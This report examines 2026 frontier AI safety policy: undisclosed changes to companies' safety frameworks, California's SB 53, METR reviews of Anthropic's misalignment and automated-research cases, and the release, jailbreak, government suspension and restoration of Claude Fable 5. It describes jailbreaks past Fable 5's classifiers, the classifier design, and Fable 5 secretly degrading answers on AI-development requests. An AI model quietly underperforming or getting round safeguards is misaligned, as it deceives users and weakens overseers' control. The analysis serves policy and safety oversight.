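Anthropic made 86 material changes to its safety framework between versions 2.2 and 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 67% if partially announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 31% if they are not (the lenient rate). Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral promises. But it did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or connect the revision with moving its security-audit commitments to another document.

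In the eight of twelve pairs where the company published an account of its revisions, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no such account.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
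| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The choice of measure matters because about a third of all material changes fall between the two measures. The company said something about these changes, but too little for a reader to know what had happened. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new wording is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without the figure or the dates, and the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

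Zhu found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. This figure leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If all of those counted as strengthening, the 230 would make up 48% of all changes. The 75% figure alone therefore doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

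Companies also disclosed weakened promises less often than strengthened ones. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, all except Anthropic's first major revision. Zhu suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be keen on the new measures they have added, and does not accuse anyone of concealment. Either way, anyone relying on a company's summary would get too favourable an impression.

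A model from Anthropic's Claude family first sorted all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually. Later checks by other runs and models led to further corrections, but no other person coded any of the material independently. Two different Claude models sorted a sample of fifty and agreed well with Zhu on whether changes were material. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced the changes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The strict rate on that sample was 58% in Zhu's coding and 52% or 55% in the models', so the overall finding does not depend on one coder, though the exact percentage does. All the models were made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

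The strict rate also falls from 64% to 49% if each section of a framework counts once, instead of each commitment. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries' safety standards, so these rates don't show whether frontier AI companies are unusually bad at this.

The study suggests that publishing redlines would be an easy remedy. Anthropic has published them for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, and a redline shows every change to the text. Zhu examined the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. A reader with only the changelog and the version history would have missed two of them on the strict measure. Longer explanations helped little, and lists with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, but eight pairs are too few to be sure of either finding. Zhu recommends that the law require developers to list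 every material change and its direction. With a redline alone, readers would still have to work out which edits matter.

### What California requires when a framework or model changes

California made these voluntary documents mandatory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If they materially modify the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

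The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. An update like OpenAI's in April 2025, which changed a model's behaviour without making it a new product, might or might not require a report, depending on the developer's own criteria.

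SB 53 is stronger than a voluntary policy because it legally requires companies to follow their own frameworks. If a company doesn't, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is 0.2% of the annual revenue at which a company counts as large. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, the law firm ZwillGen notes.

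But the law holds a company only to its current framework. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can lawfully remove it first, without anyone's approval, and publish the new text and its reasons up to 30 days later. Zhu points out that the act leaves "material modification" undefined and does not require a list of changes, so a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying the commitments it has weakened. The EU's code of practice goes slightly further by asking for a changelog on how and why a framework changed. In Zhu's sample, the strict rate of silence was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed after. With only three pairs before and five after, the increase is not evidence that the law made matters worse, but the sample shows no improvement.

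According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes, among other things, lawful activity by the federal government and information that a model outputs if that information is already publicly available in much the same form.

A company can also decide which of its promises the law will cover. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Calvin criticised the compliance framework as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. The framework does exceed the legal minimum in promising a changelog with each material update. Zhu found that the changelog described four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

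### How complete Anthropic's safety case was

Version 3.0 relies on published arguments where the old policy relied on a pause, so it matters a good deal whether those arguments are sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports from 2026. The February report's section on automated research covers the risk that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that safety work falls behind. In May, METR (2026) found that this section did not adequately support its conclusion.

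Anthropic's second report, published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low", from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three Anthropic models carried out during internal tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months. If so, Anthropic had treated an incomplete safeguard as complete, and none of the policy's thresholds or deadlines had revealed the gap.

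The report also shows that much depends on who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's warning sign for automated research is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The company said it had not reached that point, but was less confident of this than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to this threshold among the policy changes since February. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks at the company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported their conclusion that progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

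METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. METR could make this objection because the threshold contains a number. It could have disputed far less if the threshold had used a phrase like Google DeepMind's "historical rates". Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive.

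For METR's review of the misalignment section, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the wider access that Anthropic later announced for outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

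METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Jurkovic and colleagues based that view mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic's case for safety was thus incomplete on safeguards and training, which will matter more as models become too capable for their limits to protect people. By August, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model more capable than any it had described before. The current policy does not oblige the company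 to pause after a review like this one while it completes the work.

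## Claude Fable 5: released, suspended and restored with new safeguards

By June 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer obliged it to pause a release, but the US government could still force it to. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model. Three days later the Commerce Department put export controls on it, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier, and Anthropic made four commitments to the government about future models. This is the clearest case of a developer and a government settling changes to a model already in use. They did so in under three weeks, but had to improvise because they had not agreed beforehand what kind of failure should lead to a withdrawal.

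### Mythos Preview and the conditions for wider release

Fable 5 followed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not offer to the public. Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and at writing exploits, the code that uses them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

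Project Glasswing was a trusted-access programme for this model. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview more widely, but hoped eventually to offer everyone models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a new model from its weaker Opus line, where a failure would do less damage. It did not say how well the safeguards had to perform, so the company would judge when they were ready.

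Anthropic did run the trial on weaker models. Unlike Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came with classifiers against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document on testing that accompanied Fable 5, describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to get each model to complete a set of short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic designed and ran this test itself, and many of the tasks were simple, but the improvement is large.

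### One model, two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had them. The two shared the same weights and differed only in their classifiers and access rules. These controls mattered because the model was good at writing exploits. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

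Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard screens every request with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious requests to a separate AI classifier, and the two together determine whether to block them. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Other classifiers do the same for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

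Many cybersecurity requests are hard to judge because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. Anthropic sorts them into four categories. Fable 5 blocks prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks high-risk requests, such as writing an exploit, which are part of a professional tester's job but can do great harm. Low-risk requests include finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign requests include debugging and installing security updates.

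No classifier separates these categories perfectly, so Anthropic set Fable 5's to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests start at 70. If it blocks only requests that score 70 or higher, an attacker can get a dangerous request through by disguising it so that it scores 65. Lowering the threshold to 40 would stop that request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. The margin also limits what most jailbreaks achieve, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material that was unlikely to be dangerous anyway.

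Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they heavily affected some users. The company sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to illustrate how strict the filters were. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

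Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and promised to reduce false alarms after launch. It had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. This is a fairly safe way to release a product with unfinished safeguards, because the flaws lead to blocked requests for users rather than attacks on the public.

The UK's AI Security Institute had not finished testing the model's safeguards by launch day. Within a few hours of getting access, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute called these results interim and was working on a stronger attack.

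Other tests were more encouraging. In a public competition, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all of the dangerous abilities. A smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic published all of this at launch and said that no model was likely to be completely resistant to jailbreaks. It planned to make serious ones slow and expensive to develop, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could spot attacks and respond.

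Anthropic made its first change to the released model within a day, and it concerned AI development rather than hacking. The company had also limited Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, and at first the model gave worse answers to such requests without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Late on 10 June Anthropic announced that it would openly send these requests to Opus 4.8. It updated the system card the next day and listed the edits in a changelog.

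### From Amazon's report to the return

In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials several times that Fable 5 was coming and they had not objected. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that officials had told the company to expect the first test case for President Trump's new executive order on AI.

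On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, told the administration that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The officials decided to block access and Trump approved the decision soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

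Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

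The order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, wherever they lived. This included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had not built a system that could reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could not apply the kind of narrow restriction that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. It suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require a complete shutdown.

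Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, first eased the controls on 26 June, when he wrote that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when he withdrew all the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Mythos 5 had returned only to some US organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

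### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The fix took at most 18 days, including the negotiations, and did not change the model's weights.

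The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. At launch the company had promised to make its safeguards more precise, but its first major revision made them less precise. A customer who bought access on 9 June expecting fewer blocked requests therefore had more of them in July. That may have been a reasonable tradeoff for restoring the model, but it shows how a new finding can lead a developer to depart from its planned revisions.

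Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both "extraordinarily strong". This support is useful because CAISI has no product to sell, but Anthropic relayed it without the underlying results. The reported assessment also raises a question about the order, because it covers the safeguards that were already in place on 12 June. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and does not measure how well the classifier would work against a different one.

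The settlement matches the original order poorly. Lutnick's 12 June letter was about foreign nationals, particularly the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. None of the changes Anthropic announced restricts access by nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how the company had addressed that concern.

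The government described the deal in more general terms. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, it lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". The model's availability to Anthropic's customers still depended on one official's judgement, and there was no published standard for that judgement.

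### Was the order justified?

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had not reached anything dangerous. The model had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line. The company concluded that the technique had only got into the safety margin, and that withdrawing models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

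Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had got the kind of help defenders need from AI every day. Anthropic had given her the report, but she has long experience in this field and argued her case publicly. An open letter asking the government to lift the controls drew more than 125 signatures, according to Fortune (2026). Signers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA).

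According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is its weakest argument, because Anthropic said that Mythos 5 did this better than any other model, and the Firefox results support the company. If the signatories were right, Anthropic would hardly have needed two versions. But the letter's case depends on whether Amazon's technique gave access to those stronger abilities, not on whether other models matched them. The comparison with weaker models suggests that the technique did not give such access.

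Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says that officials had the NSA look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The government has more access to secret intelligence than Anthropic's outside supporters, so it may have known something they did not. But it gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and its letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

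The administration also objected to how Anthropic reacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, and had not dismissed it as isolated. Anthropic's side replied that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. If the source is right, the order was partly a punishment for the company's attitude, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. Still, a regulator has some reason to care about attitude, because when a safeguard fails after release, public safety depends on how quickly the developer takes the report seriously.

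There was also a good argument for acting before all the facts were known. The UK institute had already made progress towards a broader jailbreak, and a weakness that yields something minor at first may yield something worse within days. Suspending a hosted model is reversible, but the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or power company may not be. This argument supported a short pause on Fable 5 while experts checked the report, but gave much less support for suspending Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had it without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The suspension stopped them from using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical software.

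The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department relied on a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it had never used before, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Other specialists pointed out that the export regulations do not cover remote access, which is how customers use a hosted model. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

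On the public evidence, Amazon's finding did not justify shutting down both models for over two weeks. Anthropic's comparison is specific, and other researchers who have the report could repeat it. The government has published nothing comparable, but evidence that might change this conclusion is the kind a government would keep secret.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable 5's return. The draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions.

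| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks and targets |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
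| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can then raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they cannot lower it. This is a sensible protection against a developer playing down a problem in its own product. However, if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how widely it works.

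Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone find Log4Shell with a model at that time would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today the same result would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The level would then determine how fast a developer has to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple banks or power grids, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has opened a programme on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne for researchers who find jailbreaks in Fable 5. Its June post does not give response times for less serious cases. A regulator would want those, as well as a limit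 on how long a developer may take to confirm the severity, because the response time is counted only from that confirmation.

If weaker models can do everything the jailbroken Fable 5 did, the capability gain is zero and Amazon's report rates CJS-0 on the scale, which would hardly justify an emergency order. If the officials were right that the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. The two sides could therefore have used the same scale on 12 June and still disagreed completely, but they would have known what they disagreed about, and a few hours of testing by someone both trusted could have resolved it.

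Another problem is that the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. As more developers release models with strong hacking abilities, those tools improve and a given jailbreak scores lower. Each company could then truthfully say that breaking its safeguards adds little, even as attackers become much more capable. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 had a similar weakness when it compared the full model with a version it had already released. The scale is suited to deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it cannot show whether the overall risk from such models is acceptable.

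### Whether Anthropic kept its promises

The clearest public evidence concerns the promise to cut false alarms. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, took advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that the new version allows a wider range of harmless uses and still generally catches harmful requests and risky research. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, calls the reduction in false alarms substantial. By its own account, Anthropic therefore kept this part of its launch promise within about two months.

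In July, Anthropic said Fable 5 would keep blocking high-risk cybersecurity requests until the company had better ways to limit access to people it could trust. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals access to models with fewer blocks. The programme now has three levels of access, and the Glasswing members are moving to one of them. The expansion doesn't help ordinary programmers whose debugging triggers the classifier. Moussouris criticised the stricter guardrails for slowing down defenders while attackers carried on, and pointed out that the bugs remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them.

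The four commitments Anthropic made to the government on 30 June are harder to check. Anthropic has since released version 5.1 of both models and, in November, version 5.2.

Anthropic's most important commitment is to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. The government will be able to test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic staff. There is little public evidence that this happened for 5.1 and 5.2. The Fable product page lists both launches and no second suspension, which is consistent with prior testing but also with officials not objecting. The commitment doesn't specify how long the government will have or whether the results will be published. Anthropic also decides which models count as a material advance, so it could leave out a smaller update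 without breaking the commitment.

Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for testing. It said it would show officials its threat reports before publication and join a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June executive order set up. The HackerOne programme and the published draft of the severity scale show that Anthropic built part of a system for handling reports, but not whether it notified officials of any particular jailbreak, or how soon. Much of that information would have to stay confidential, but a yearly count of notifications and the average delay would reveal little that attackers could use.

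Anthropic also committed to joint research, saying it would create dedicated teams and provide "a significant compute allocation". It gave no number of staff, amount of computing power or starting date, so outsiders have nothing to measure the promise against. There is as little public evidence that Anthropic has kept this promise as there is for early access.

Finally, Anthropic said it would work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation. There is some evidence of this work, because the company published its draft severity scale with detailed scoring rules and asked for criticism. But it committed only to work towards a standard, so a draft is enough to meet the commitment. The scale also covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks, a small part of what such a standard would need to cover.

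Anthropic has kept the basic arrangement from June, offering Fable to the public and reserving Mythos for approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still warns of the risks of making models this capable generally available. The Commerce Department can judge better than the public whether Anthropic has kept its commitments, because the department receives most of what the company promised. It can also reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaches those commitments. Customers would then lose the model again, possibly without learning which commitment Anthropic had broken.

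## GPT-5.6 and the US government's 30-day access period

A week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models before anyone else. Federal agencies had 60 days to work out the details. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before they finished, and the administration asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to the public 13 days later. The order did not require OpenAI to fix any problems officials found, and it does not cover changes to a model after release.

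### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The third section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out a four-step procedure for releasing frontier models. Every step is voluntary for developers.

1. The government builds a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and sets a threshold. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials.
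2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

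The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give officials access for only a week. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no minimum time between then and the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September and the public could have it on 2 October. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with their access or require them to report what they find.

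An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump abandoned that draft in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article also mentions reports of an early draft that would have made the review mandatory. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, who called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. He said lawyers who draft such orders had told him the 30 days were calendar days.

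Thirty calendar days is about 21 working days, about as long as frontier companies already give outside evaluators. The short period makes developers more likely to take part, which matters because the scheme is voluntary. But if the review runs alongside other launch preparations and never delays a release, developers will have little time to fix a serious fault that officials find in the fourth week.

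The section ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This is narrower than a White House official's later statement that the order bars any mandatory licensing of AI models. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The Commerce Department used such authority to impose export controls on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order.

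The choice of partners also drew criticism. The law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order gives the government a role in deciding who gets a model early and on what terms, but sets no criteria for choosing. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such a role against companies it was in conflict with. His concern had some basis, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and the company had sued.

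### The unpublished framework

The White House said the agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it, or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

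The framework was finished, but an official would not say how the government would disclose test results, which metrics would apply or when any of it would take effect, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Officials were still discussing these points with the companies.

The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and the tasks may describe methods that work against real systems. These reasons don't apply to the procedure. The government could disclose how long its reviews take, who receives the results and what happens when a model does badly, and none of this would help an attacker. Customers and other governments need that information to judge how much to rely on a completed review.

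In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, because no expert outside the government can then catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor would use up some of the 30 days, but the article considers the delay manageable.

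Supporters of the voluntary scheme argue that early access now is better than a mandatory system that arrives years late. They have a point, since drafting a law takes time and models improve every few months. But the scheme's usefulness in the meantime depends on what officials do with their access, and GPT-5.6 was the first case to give any indication of that.

### Why OpenAI started with 20 customers

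Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. He said this was the best way to get to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. The request came from the White House's science and technology office and its national cyber director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

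The preview began on 26 June and covered three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. About 20 companies had access through OpenAI's API and its programming tool, Codex, but ChatGPT users did not. Accounts differ on how the companies were chosen. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were taking part. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

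OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had accepted a short-term restriction because it considered this the strongest path to wider availability within weeks. In the meantime, it would help the administration develop the framework and a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

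On 7 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" after more testing and meetings. The Commerce Department's CAISI ran the tests and had also tested Fable 5's safeguards. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. The general release followed on 9 July in ChatGPT, Codex, the API and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. ChatGPT users needed at least a Plus subscription to use Sol, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

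A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

This seems to be legally right, but OpenAI had strong practical reasons to agree. When Altman spoke to his staff, Fable 5 had been offline for 12 days under a government order, and OpenAI could not know when it would return. Refusing a request from the same administration would have been risky, whatever the order said about licensing.

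The GPT-5.6 preview also differed from the procedure in the executive order. The framework did not exist yet, and the order's 30-day access period comes before trusted partners get a model. The government asked OpenAI to limit the model to its partners until officials had finished their tests, a restriction the order does not mention. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before 26 June, but did not say how long they had to examine them.

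### What the 13 days were for

The government wanted to test the model's security before a wider release. This explains the delay to the public release better than it explains the choice of 20 companies, because officials can test a model that has no customers.

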